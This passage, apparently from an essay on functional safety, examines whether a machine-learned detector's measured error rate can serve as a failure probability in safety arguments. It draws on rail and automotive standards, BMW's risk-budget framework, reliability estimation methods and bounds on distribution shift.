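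Daniels and Tudor would replace statistical evaluation with formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. (Tudor works for D-RisQ, which makes a tool for this.) They admit that requirements are the weak point even in aviation, and give examples of software that met its requirements and still contributed to an accident. Ladkin objects that avoiding statistics has drawbacks too. He knows of a company that makes sensors whose software predates IEC 61508 and hasn't failed in decades. To use the sensors in a new safety-critical application, the company would nominally have to rewrite the software to the standard's rules, which might introduce new bugs.

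### Why learned components fit the model best

Daniels and Tudor allow one exception to their criticism. They write that the Bernoulli assumption might be justified for a software interlock written in pure logic "with no state", meaning that it stores nothing between runs. A standard image classifier also stores nothing between images once it has been trained. Each trial consists of classifying one image and comparing the output with the correct label. The classifier has no counter that could overflow, and testers can draw images at random and present them in any order.

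Formal proof is also a poor substitute for testing here. To prove that a pedestrian detector is correct, someone would have to define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and nobody knows how.

A practical problem with testing reliable software also doesn't apply to learned components. Daniels and Tudor say that the statistical models require a run without failures, and that engineers who find a failure have to start again. This is true if the engineers change the program after each failure. If they leave it unchanged, they can estimate its failure probability from any number of failures, and more failures make the estimate more precise in relative terms. Developers of a learned detector expect errors, so they can count them without restarting the test.

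Independent trials are harder to define for whole perception systems. If a camera takes 30 pictures of one pedestrian, the detector may miss the person in all 30 for the same reason, so counting them as 30 independent trials would exaggerate the evidence. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) therefore count only the frame in which an object first appears. A tracker that follows people from frame to frame stores information between images, so each of its trials must cover a longer period, perhaps a whole crossing. A model that keeps learning in service has no fixed error probability.

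When the classifier is fixed and the sample is representative, however, the reliability argument refutes the existence claim and makes the estimation claim hard to defend. Some engineers have then asked where the resulting number should go in a safety assessment.

### Charging a model's errors to the hardware's allowance

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, give the most literal answer. They argue that the usual treatment of systematic failures, which is to make them rare enough to ignore, does not work for a learned model. Fitting a model to data is a statistical procedure, like fitting a line to points on a graph, and some error will remain however carefully developers do it. They would therefore count the model's errors toward the system's allowance for random dangerous failures, which engineers normally use for hardware.

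At safety integrity level 1, a function may fail on at most one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe suggest giving half of this allowance, 0.05, to the hardware and half to the model. This adds a failure probability for software to one for hardware, which the no-probability position rules out.

They work through a model that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured number. Within each class the number follows a normal distribution, and the model calls an object "left" if the number is at or below a threshold $z$. If it is dangerous to mistake a "left" object for a "right" one, the probability of a dangerous error on a "left" object is

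$$\alpha = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z - m_L}{\sigma_L}\right)$$

where $m_L$ and $\sigma_L$ are the mean and standard deviation of the "left" class and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Nobody knows $m_L$ and $\sigma_L$ exactly, so the developers estimate them from a sample and replace each estimate with an unfavourable confidence limit. Each limit has a probability $\gamma$ of not being unfavourable enough. Braband and Schäbe charge for that too, so the model's total is $\alpha + 2\gamma$. They divide the 0.05 into $\alpha = 0.025$ and $\gamma = 0.0125$.

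Suppose "left" is people and "right" is windblown litter in front of the shuttle, and a sample of 100 people has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. If these figures were exact, a threshold of 13.9 would leave 2.5% of people on the wrong side. The unfavourable limits, a mean of about 10.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.4, raise the threshold to 15.1, so the shuttle will brake for more litter. With a sample of 10,000 people, the threshold could come down to 14.0.

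The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. At level 4, the limit is one failure in 10,000 demands, and dividing it in the same proportions leaves $\alpha = 0.000025$. The threshold would have to be about four standard deviations above the mean. A sample of 100 people almost certainly contains nobody that far out, so the estimate there comes from the assumed curve rather than the data. If one person in a thousand wore something that made them score like litter, the true error probability would be at least 40 times the calculated one. Daniels and Tudor make a similar criticism of financial models, which used normal distributions and underestimated the chance of a crash.

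Braband and Schäbe call the example academic and say that it assumes the true model is known. For now, they suggest either using AI only where its errors can do no serious harm or having a simpler conventional system check its decisions and block the dangerous ones. They also ask, as a challenge, what checkable assumptions would let anyone make a safety argument for a classifier that separates two classes of points on a plane, without knowing what produced the points.

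### Adding up a failure probability from small cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, took up a version of this challenge from Siemens Mobility, Braband's employer. Dong and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, then extended the method to images and robots. The aim is to estimate the probability $\lambda$ that a classifier gets the next random input wrong. They divide the space of possible inputs into $m$ small cells and calculate

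$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

where $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the classifier errs on an input from that cell. The sum has the same form as the shuttle's sum over day and night, but with thousands of tiny contexts.

Each cell has to be small enough that all the points in it have the same correct label. Zhao and colleagues measure the smallest distance between points from different classes in the data, and make the cells narrower than that. In the Siemens problem, where all points lie in a square with sides of length 1, that distance is 0.004013, so they choose cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

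Next they estimate how often inputs will fall in each cell. They place a smooth bump over every data point and add the bumps together, a technique called kernel density estimation. To get $\mathrm{Op}_i$, they multiply the height of the resulting surface at the cell's centre by the cell's area, 0.000016. This works only if the data have the same distribution as the inputs the classifier receives in use. Zhao and colleagues warn that training sets often have a different distribution, because developers balance the classes on purpose.

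To find $\lambda_i$, they feed the classifier random points from the cell and count the errors, assuming that inputs are spread evenly within a cell. They take the correct label from the data points in the cell. If those points have conflicting labels, they set $\lambda_i$ to 1, the worst possible value. If the cell is empty, they use the majority vote of the classifier's own outputs as the correct label.

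Finally, they add up the products and combine the uncertainties of all the estimates. They treat the estimates as independent, which they admit is hard to justify. The table gives their results for the Siemens problem and two other artificial datasets. The unweighted column shows what $\lambda$ would be if every cell were equally common.

| Dataset | Ordinary test error | Unweighted average over cells | Estimated $\lambda$ |
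|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |

In the Siemens problem, most errors occur near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common. Weighting the cells by the operational profile therefore raises the error estimate by nearly two-thirds compared with an unweighted average.

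The comparison with ordinary test error is more troubling, because the two rates differ almost tenfold in the sparse dataset. If the test points came from the operational profile, their error rate estimates the same probability as $\lambda$, and the two should agree apart from sampling error. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower values of $\lambda$ to the classifiers' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input seldom alter the output. Another likely cause is that the classifier's own vote decides which label counts as correct in an empty cell, so a cell where the classifier is always wrong contributes no errors. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the vote is a strong assumption where a classifier performs very badly.

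The confidence limits look doubtful as well. For the Siemens problem, the published 97.5% upper limit is 0.004899, barely above the estimate. That limit would be right if the figure listed as the variance, 0.000004, were the standard deviation. If 0.000004 is the variance, the limit should be about 0.0088.

Dong and colleagues use a different procedure for images, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. They use a neural network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, and use those numbers to estimate how common each kind of image is. They then take a random sample of images, test the classifier on slightly altered versions of each one, and average the results, giving more weight to the common kinds. They assume that the main source of uncertainty is testing only a sample of images, and ignore the other sources.

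They tried this on two standard image collections, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small colour photographs. For each, they trained one classifier normally and another on images altered to fool it, a method called adversarial training.

| Classifier | Ordinary test error | Estimated $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal training | 0.0235 | 0.00047 |
| Digits, adversarial training | 0.0212 | 0.00018 |
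| Photographs, normal training | 0.0854 | 0.315 |
| Photographs, adversarial training | 0.1628 | 0.097 |

For digits, the estimate after normal training is about a fiftieth of the test error. For photographs it is nearly four times the test error, because the normally trained classifier often misclassifies slightly altered photographs. It misclassified about 42% of the altered versions of one photograph that Dong and colleagues examined. Which photograph classifier is better also depends on the measure, since adversarial training nearly doubles the test error but cuts the estimated $\lambda$ by more than two-thirds. To choose between the two classifiers, a developer would have to know whether real inputs resemble the test photographs or their altered versions.

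The estimates also depend on details of the method. Zhao and colleagues had earlier estimated 0.0365, 77 times the later figure, for a digit classifier with the same training and test errors. They had defined the cells differently and tested only the most common ones. Plain counts of errors in random samples vary far less, so they remain the best evidence against the estimation claim. Elaborate models built on those counts bring back some of the variation that Leveson complains about.

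In one check, Dong and colleagues applied the method to CORONET, a decision tree with 11 inputs that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The result agreed with a direct count over 100,000 random samples.

They also tried to connect $\lambda$ to hazards. In a simulated tank, an underwater robot had to inspect objects such as pipes and gas canisters while keeping a safe distance. The team asked what would happen if data passing between the robot's components were wrong, late or missing, and traced how misclassifying an object could lead the robot to get too close. They put this chain of events into a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to combine the probabilities of component failures. Misclassification is a separate event at the bottom of the tree, where the estimated $\lambda$ would go. But the team could not set a numerical safety target because they lacked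 adequate records of how safely human divers and remote operators do the same work. They also left three other functions of the detector for future work: locating objects, detecting them in time and tracking them.

A second robot, a real one on wheels, had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered its average precision in testing from 0.99 to 0.80 overall, and to 0.52 for one-way signs. Average precision is a score out of 1 that reflects both missed signs and false detections. Dong and colleagues conclude that training for robustness can make a classifier less reliable overall if it lowers ordinary accuracy too much.

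### Inferring unsafe control actions from defect records

Hand-written software rarely comes with thousands of labelled trials, so engineers who want a probability for it have to look elsewhere. Idaho National Laboratory's *Software Failure Modes* describes part of a method called BAHAMAS, which starts from records of past software defects. Analysts sorted these defects by type, such as errors in an algorithm or in timing, and by the kind of unsafe control action or unsafe information flow that each could cause. The probability of a failure of kind $x$ is then

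$$P(x) = \sum_i P(x \mid \text{type}_i)\,P(\text{type}_i)$$

The sum is over the types of defect. The first factor in each term is the probability that a defect of that type leads to a failure of kind $x$, and it comes from the records.

The four kinds of failure, labelled A to D, apparently match STPA's four ways for a control action to be unsafe, since timing defects mostly fall under C and actions that come too early or too late are third in STPA's list. Suppose a program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an algorithm defect and a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing a timing defect. In the records, these defects have probabilities of 0.124 and 0.524 of causing a kind C failure. The program's probability of a kind C failure is therefore 0.001 × 0.124 + 0.0005 × 0.524, or about 0.0004.

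The method thus gives probabilities to Leveson's unit of analysis, but on much weaker evidence than a detector's test provides. Its estimate for timing defects is 0.524 ± 0.423. For documentation defects, it gives each of the four kinds of failure a probability of 0.25 ± 0.25, which amounts to having no information. Idaho National Laboratory also assumes that every defect in the program becomes active and that no two become active together.

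That assumption removes the operational profile from the calculation. Under this formula, the calendar program would get the same failure probability whether it ran for one afternoon in June or for a whole leap year. The reliability tradition answered Leveson by saying that failures are random because inputs are, but BAHAMAS, at least in this form, doesn't account for the inputs. A detector's test counts its own failures on sampled inputs, so someone could accept the detector's error rate as a probability and still agree with Leveson about numbers like the ones BAHAMAS produces.

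## The case that a rate holds only while its conditions are enforced

A position between Leveson's and the reliability researchers' is that the measured rate is a real probability, but only while someone maintains the conditions under which it was measured. The shuttle's operator can partly control those conditions by choosing the route, the timetable and the weather in which the shuttle runs. Engineers already treat hardware failure rates in much the same way.

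### Keeping a probability law in force

Schäbe describes two problems that can arise when an engineer takes a hardware failure rate from a laboratory or a handbook and uses it under different conditions. The new conditions can change the probability law. For example, a mechanical part that carries a heavier load in service than in the laboratory still fails at random, but at a different rate. The new conditions can also make the law inapplicable. An unprotected device fails as soon as the high voltage that powers a railway's trains reaches it, so the laboratory failure rate is useless.

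Schäbe argues that, given these two dangers, many of the measures that safety standards prescribe against systematic failures serve a second purpose besides making such failures rare, which is to help keep the probability law in force. For instance, manufacturers may run new components for a while so that the weak ones fail before delivery (burn-in), and operators may replace components before they wear out. Together these keep the failure rate roughly constant, as the usual calculations assume. But the experts who compiled the measures relied on experience and did not have this purpose in mind. Only two of the standards that Schäbe compares mention burn-in, and there is no proof that the measures are sufficient.

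"Destroy" seems too strong for the railway example. If a device always fails at high voltage, its failure probability at high voltage is one, and the engineer doesn't know how often high voltage occurs. Schäbe's other example, a hacker, is more convincing because an attacker looks for whatever makes the system fail and does it on purpose.

Schäbe does not discuss learned components, so applying the argument to them is an inference, but both dangers seem to carry over. Running the shuttle later into the evening changes the probability law, and mud on the camera lens resembles the high voltage. The hacker's counterpart is someone who designs stickers to fool a vision system. The National Academies report that researchers have done this with real objects. A random sample of ordinary street scenes would not show how often such attacks will happen.

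The protective measures carry over less well to learned components. Burn-in and early replacement deal with physical weaknesses and wear, which a fixed network doesn't have. The equivalent measures for a network might be cleaning the camera, forbidding unreviewed software updates and running the shuttle only at the hours and on the streets covered by its test sample. Hardware engineers have decades of experience with which measures matter, while developers of learned components have much less.

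### Putting simpler parts around the learned one

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reach a similar position by considering software, starting with the limits of testing. If engineers know only that a system has run for $n$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $n$ hours without failing is about even. Testing alone therefore cannot feasibly support a target as strict as civil aerospace's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

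Aircraft software meets such targets because engineers also study how it works. Suppose that this study makes them 95% confident that the software has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby report that $n$ failure-free hours of testing then make another $10n$ likely. To see why, let $c$ be the engineers' confidence before testing, and let $x$ be the chance that a faulty version would survive $n$ hours. If faulty software fails at a constant rate, the chance that software which has passed the test will survive $10n$ more hours is

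$$\frac{c + (1-c)\,x^{11}}{c + (1-c)\,x}$$

When $c$ is 0.95, this expression is at least 0.96 for every value of $x$, and the study of the design guarantees 0.95 of that before any testing. When $c$ is zero, the expression becomes $x^{10}$, which can be close to zero. For a learned detector, $c$ is roughly zero because its developers already know that it makes errors. Bloomfield and Rushby add that nobody understands the internal workings of such components well enough to provide the missing confidence.

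Bloomfield and Rushby would base the safety argument on simpler components around the machine-learned one. A neural network can fly an uncrewed aircraft if a conventional navigation system monitors the aircraft's position and a conventional guidance system takes over at the edge of the permitted airspace. Neither safeguard uses machine learning, so engineers can analyse both in the ordinary way. Sometimes designers can change the task to make such a safeguard possible. In their example, a driverless shuttle bus could run on a dedicated track instead of sharing its route with pedestrians.

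On a shared street, the guard must also detect pedestrians, and it may need machine learning to do that well. A conventional emergency brake can prevent some frontal collisions, but braking is not the right response to every danger, and a very sensitive brake will often stop the vehicle unnecessarily. A second learned detector could check the first, but the benefit depends on how often both miss the same person. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that the two would fail independently, since some scenes are hard for any detector.

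The measured rate still has a role in this scheme, though a smaller one. Bloomfield and Rushby want the overall argument to need only weak assumptions about learned parts, and they loosely equate weak assurance with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Testers can support a figure like that with a few thousand demands, if they sample from the operational profile and judge each response correctly.

The shuttle's detector led to 0.00058 unsafe control actions per hour, 58 times the limit for level 1, the most lenient level of IEC 61508. If a guard stopped all but 1 in 1,000 of them and failed independently of the detector, the rate would fall to 0.00000058 per hour, within the limit for level 2. If the detector's true error rate were ten times the measured one, the shuttle would still meet level 1. A good guard therefore lets the designers tolerate a much less accurate estimate of the detector's error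 rate.

Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend checking the assumptions behind a safety argument while the system is operating. For example, a car's developers might assume that it will stay at least a metre away from pedestrians, and have it record every time it comes closer. If this happens more often than they predicted, one of their assumptions has probably failed, even if nobody has been hurt.

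### How BMW divided a risk target

BMW has applied a version of the middle position to a production car. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind the company's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3, the driver can look away from the road but has to take over on request. The framework's worked examples use illustrative numbers, not BMW's real ones.

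The target is that the system should cause injuries less often than human drivers do, by some safety margin. In the example, accident statistics show 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of manual driving. Before the margin, this limits the system to 0.00000015 severe or fatal injuries per hour. Analysts then divide the permitted risk among hazard scenarios. For a scenario that arises suddenly and is soon over, the injury rate is

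$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_s\, p_b\, p_c\, p_i$$

where $\lambda_s$ is how often the scenario occurs per hour, $p_b$ is the probability that the system behaves dangerously in it, $p_c$ is the probability that a collision follows, and $p_i$ is the probability that the collision causes an injury of the given severity.

The designers use these estimates to decide what to do. Trees falling into the gap between the car and the vehicle ahead would cause a severe injury only about six times in ten billion hours, so the designers accept the risk and do nothing. In another case, automatic lane changes would need a failure rate that looks unrealistically low for the planned sensors, so the engineers advise dropping the feature.

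A vehicle that has stopped partly in the car's lane needs a technical solution. The car meets one every 50 hours, will certainly hit it without reacting, and will kill someone in one collision out of ten. If the designers allow this scenario one fatal accident per billion hours, the system may fail to react in only 1 encounter out of 2 million:

$$p_b = \frac{10^{-9}}{0.02 \times 1 \times 0.1} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

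Nobody could stage 2 million encounters on a test track. The system in the example therefore uses three separate channels, based on radar, a camera and a laser scanner, and brakes when at least two of them signal that it should. Each channel has its own neural network, trained on separate data. To estimate a channel's failure probability from $k$ misses in $n$ trials, Werling and colleagues use the Bayesian formula $(k+1)/(n+2)$. This is the expected value of the probability after the test, assuming that all values from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand.

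In 1,000 staged encounters, the three channels miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times, so their estimated failure probabilities are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. The formula avoids an estimate of zero for the channel with no misses, but it is not a cautious limit, since the rule of three would give 0.003 for that channel. If the channels fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same obstacle is

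$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 0.000011$$

Testing the system as a single unit would take about 100,000 failure-free encounters to give the same estimate, so the design reduces testing a hundredfold. The estimate is still 22 times the permitted failure probability.

The hundredfold saving comes from the independence assumption that Leveson objects to. Werling and colleagues warn that radar and laser scanners can both have trouble telling a stationary object from its background. If both sensors failed together in 1 encounter in 10,000, the system would fail about ten times as often as calculated. A series of 1,000 tests would have about a 90% chance of including no such encounter.

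To deal with shared causes, engineers first look for conditions that affect the sensors. They vary several conditions at once, because some matter only in combination. In one simulated example, turning the stopped vehicle at an angle has no effect on the detection distance when the car is slow but a large effect when it is fast. Testing different angles only at low speed would miss this. Engineers then use data from several sources to put the important conditions into a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities influence which, with a probability distribution for each.

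| Quantity | Main source |
|---|---|
| How often a scenario occurs, and at what speeds and positions | Cars that customers already drive |
| How far away each sensor detects an obstacle | Test-track experiments and development vehicles |
| Whether the car stops in time | Physical model of braking |
| How badly a collision injures people | Accident statistics and crash simulations |
| Which quantities influence each other | Expert judgement and experiments |

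A computer then draws 100,000 random encounters from the network. In the example, this gives 0.0000011 severe or fatal injuries per hour from the blocked lane alone, more than seven times the human rate for all scenarios together. The published margin of error of about 20% covers only the randomness of the simulation, not mistakes in the model.

In the simulation, the car's speed contributes most to the risk, so the designers limit how much faster the car may travel than traffic in the next lane. They set the limit so that the total risk fits the budget. This keeps the car out of conditions in which the networks' errors do the most harm, as the middle position recommends, but does not make the networks more accurate. In the example system, the driver also has to take over in rain and before roadworks. After release, a team reviews the fleet's emergency manoeuvres around the clock and can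 have the system switched off on particular stretches of road. Werling and colleagues report that BMW's system is performing within expected norms, but they give no figures.

Some flaws are never assigned a probability. Werling and colleagues write that there is no broadly accepted way to validate software reliability statistically, citing Daniels and Tudor. Programming errors therefore fall under the qualitative rules of ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for faults in electronics and software. For the program that counts the three channels' votes, these rules include automated code analysis and tests that run every line and branch. Random hardware failures need a numerical analysis only at the higher integrity levels. Scenarios that nobody thought of are not assigned a probability either, and Werling and colleagues know of no method that can claim to find them all.

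The final risk figure therefore covers known scenarios and modelled errors, on the assumption that programming errors are rare enough to ignore. If the camera channel misses an obstacle, the miss has a probability in the framework when it results from what the network learned, but not when a bug in the surrounding code causes it. A reliability researcher could fairly call this inconsistent, since both failures depend on the inputs. The distinction is practical, because engineers can observe enough detection errors to model them.

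### How standards class a learned component's errors

The distinction between bugs and detection errors also runs through the road-vehicle standards. More general documents on AI and safety draw the lines differently.

| Document | How it treats a learned component's errors | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | As faults, if it covers them at all | Correct every error they find |
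| ISO 21448 | As functional insufficiencies, separate from faults | Show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | As output insufficiencies | Meet performance targets for the component |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Within the existing class of systematic failures | Add measures suited to learned functions |
| National Academies report | As partly the result of statistical learning itself | Measure error rates in each scenario |

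Werling and colleagues found ISO 26262 unsuitable for perception because there will always be another combination of conditions in which a detector fails. ISO 21448 allows some errors to remain, but is vague about how to turn a risk target for the whole vehicle into targets for its parts. ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's 2024 document on AI in road vehicles, assumes that developers have already done this. BMW's budgets and simulations are meant to supply the missing method.

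*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the classification can matter, using a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Under ISO 26262, unintended activation needs no special safety measures because the driver remains responsible, but under ISO 21448 the same feature presents a hazard because the car might mistake an ordinary road beside a motorway for the motorway and offer to steer.

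Abbaspour and colleagues then draft requirements for the learned module that decides whether the car is on a permitted road. It must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. The module has to calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If it also classifies the road that often, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, so the first limit would allow 1,800 errors while the second allows only one. Abbaspour and colleagues would compare test results with an overall risk target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and tighten the requirements until the system met it.

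ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469 covers AI in safety-related systems. It discusses statistical evaluation alongside redundancy and supervisory functions that keep a system within safe limits. The certification firm Nemko notes that the report gives guidance but sets no mandatory requirements, and that it serves as a foundation for a later specification, TS 22440. That specification is still being developed, and the comment period for a draft of its volume of examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026.

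Ladkin argues that the description of AI systems in TR 5469 leaves out learned controllers. In that description, a learned model stores knowledge and a conventional algorithm consults it, for instance to make a prediction. The algorithm has no safety role of its own, so existing standards can often cover it. Ladkin's counterexample is a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew in the early 2000s. A neural network helped control the aircraft and could compensate for the loss of control surfaces, for example after battle damage. In such a system, the part that TR 5469 would treat as a conventional algorithm contains a neural network, and its commands can directly endanger the aircraft.

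This criticism also applies to error rates. Testers can compare a model's answer about an image with a label, but there may be no single correct command for a controller to give, and the effect of each command depends on those before and after it. Ladkin would put any protective function between the controller and the parts that carry out its commands, which is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

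The National Academies' classification of errors fits the middle position best. The Academies attribute the errors of learned components partly to incomplete sensing, such as when a camera cannot see behind a parked van, and partly to the components' "inherently statistical nature". But they conclude that current components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because the components' statistical assumptions discount rare events.

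### Unknown conditions and the decision to release

An operator can enforce only the conditions that somebody has identified. The operator can keep the shuttle off the road after dark because testers noticed that darkness raises the miss rate. Schäbe relies on hazard analysis to find the influences that could upset a probability law, but notes that standards differ widely in how thoroughly they guide that analysis. Leveson's argument about what such analyses miss applies here.

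Some known conditions are also hard to enforce. A clock and a satellite receiver can keep the shuttle to its timetable and route, but recognising fog or an unfamiliar kind of vehicle may take another learned component. The National Academies warn that a learned detector that checks whether the system has left its permitted conditions will make errors too and, like a detector for novel inputs, rests on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment.

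Monitoring can reveal some omissions. In the earlier example, the detector would miss a person hidden behind a sheet of board about once every 100 hours, and only one miss in ten would become an unsafe control action. If a laser scanner recorded the people the detector missed, the operator would probably learn of the problem before anything dangerous happened, though not if the first miss were the dangerous one.

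The opposite objection is that people who refuse to use numbers can't say when a system is safe enough to release. A falling tree and a blocked lane can both kill, and BMW's engineers used frequencies to decide that only the blocked lane needed three sensor channels. They could use Leveson's grades for the strength of controls to compare ways of avoiding a collision, but not to decide how many missed obstacles to tolerate.

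A defender of Leveson could answer that BMW releases its ordinary code without a failure probability, once engineers have completed the measures for the relevant integrity level. Experience from past projects supports that release criterion, but learned components do not yet have an equivalent. According to Werling and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 recommends the same development methods at every integrity level. Developers who followed it without setting error-rate targets would have no agreed way to hold a motorway pilot's detector to a stricter standard than a parking aid's.

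## Whether an error rate survives a change in the inputs

The shuttle formula uses one error probability, $e_c$, for each context. The developers measure it on test images, but the shuttle will use images taken later, perhaps of a repaved street or with an ageing camera. If $e_c$ doubles, that context's contribution to the hazard rate doubles too, even though the detector has not changed.

Some distribution shifts leave $e_c$ unchanged. If more of the crossings happen after dark, the shares $s_c$ change but each $e_c$ stays the same. But $e_c$ can change when unfamiliar inputs appear within a context, such as people on mobility scooters when the test images showed only people on foot. It can also change when the correct answer for the same images changes. If the town decides that the shuttle must stop for cyclists as well as pedestrians, ignoring cyclists becomes an error once the rule takes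 effect.

### How far the rate can move

Call an input together with its right answer a case. Let $P$ be the distribution of cases in the test for one context, and $Q$ the distribution of cases that the shuttle meets in that context in service. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of cases $A$:

$$d(P,Q) = \max_A \left|P(A) - Q(A)\right|$$

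Let $P$ be the distribution of cases in the test and $Q$ the distribution in service. The total variation distance $d$ between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of cases. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. If $E$ is the set of cases that the detector gets wrong, the error rate is $P(E)$ in the test and $Q(E)$ in service, so the two rates can differ by at most $d$.

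The same limit applies to any loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1, for example one that scores a late detection as half an error. The average of such a loss is the integral, over thresholds $t$ from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds $t$. At each threshold, the cases that exceed it form a set, whose probability changes by at most $d$. Therefore

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\right| = \left|\int_0^1 \big(Q(\ell > t) - P(\ell > t)\big)\,dt\right| \le d(P,Q)$$

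If the measured rate is 0.0002 and the distance is 0.01, the rate in service could be as high as 0.0102, about fifty times more. At that rate, with 20 crossings an hour and one miss in ten becoming an unsafe control action, the shuttle would have a hazardous event every 49 hours instead of every 2,500. This would happen if one pedestrian in a hundred rode a mobility scooter, no test image showed a scooter, and the detector missed every rider.

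A limit on the density ratio gives a much tighter bound. Suppose that no kind of case is more than $B$ times as common in service as in the test, so the densities satisfy $q \le Bp$ everywhere. Then

$$Q(E) = \int_E q \;\le\; B\int_E p = B\,P(E)$$

With $B = 5$, a measured rate of 0.0002 can rise only to 0.001. This bound multiplies the measured rate instead of adding to it, so it stays useful when errors are rare. It can also hold when the distributions are far apart. If every case in service came from the same fifth of the test distribution, the distance would be 0.8, but the error rate could still rise only fivefold. The assumption fails if service includes any case that could not have appeared in the test, such as a new kind of pedestrian, because the ratio is then infinite, however rare the case is.

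Test data alone can't establish either number, because they contain nothing from $Q$. Unlabelled images from service can give a lower bound on the distance, but not an upper bound. Developers could train a second classifier to tell test images from service images. If it is right about a fraction $a$ of a balanced set of fresh images, the distance is at least $2a - 1$, so an accuracy of 55% would indicate a distance of at least 0.1. An accuracy of 50% could mean that the distributions match, or just that the second classifier is poor. At a distance of 0.01, any classifier's accuracy would be at most 50.5%, and it takes about 40,000 images to distinguish that from guessing. The density ratio is even harder to establish, because it may be largest for the images that are rarest in the test data, and developers know least about those.

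Unlabeled images also can't show whether the right answers have changed. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a version of the bound for trained classifiers with separate terms for the distance between the inputs and the average change in the right answer. The new rule about cyclists would leave the distance term at zero.

The bounds compare two error rates that both exist, so none of this supports the existence claim. It does support the estimation claim, because a developer who has measured an error rate of 0.0002 and knows nothing about $Q$ has no upper limit on the rate in service.

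### Labels from one distribution and inputs from another

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked what a learning algorithm can achieve with labelled examples from one distribution and unlabelled examples from another. They considered three assumptions. The first is that the two sets of inputs are similar, meaning that simple rules can't separate them. The second is that some classifier of the type in use has a low error rate on both distributions. The third, called covariate shift, is that each input has the same right answer in both. They report that the first two assumptions together are enough for successful learning. Covariate shift with only one of the other two is not enough for any algorithm.

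Their example uses closely spaced points on a line, numbered in order. The labelled data contain only odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the unlabelled data contain only even-numbered points. The inputs are similar because any interval contains nearly the same share of each set. Covariate shift also holds, since no point belongs to both sets, so no labels can conflict. But the even points might all be 0 or all be 1, and the data fit both possibilities equally well. Any classifier's error rates on the even points under the two possibilities sum to 1, so under one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

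The theorems are about training, but the example also applies to an already trained classifier. If its error rate on the even points is 0.0002 under one possibility, it is 0.9998 under the other. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result. Unless we restrict the kind of classifier, we can work out its accuracy on new inputs only if our assumptions and data together determine how likely each answer is to be right for every new input.

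Under some assumptions, testers can estimate the error rate on changed inputs from the original test. Under covariate shift, if every new input could also have occurred in the test, they can reweight the test errors by how much more or less common each input has become. Under label shift, people, for example, look the same as before but make up a different share of the objects, so testers can reweight the errors by the change in that share. But they need to know which kind of shift has occurred.

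A crude hypothetical detector reports a person whenever it sees an upright shape. In the test, half the objects are people and half are rubbish bags. Nine in ten people are upright and nine in ten bags are low, so the detector misses one person in ten. In service, only 18% of shapes are upright. Label shift and covariate shift could both produce the same unlabelled images, but they lead to different miss rates. Under label shift, people now make up a tenth of the objects, and the detector still misses one in ten of them. Under covariate shift, a low shape still has a one in ten chance of being a person, but there are many more low shapes. People then make up about 24% of the objects, and the detector misses about a third of them.

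*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the type of shift as generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. A wrong guess can greatly increase the error rate. Ben-David and colleagues construct two problems with the same labelled distribution and the same new inputs. Reweighting the training data lowers the classifier's error rate on the new inputs from 1 to 0 in one problem and raises it from 0 to 1 in the other. Ben-David and Urner add in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, and the number of possible camera images is enormous.

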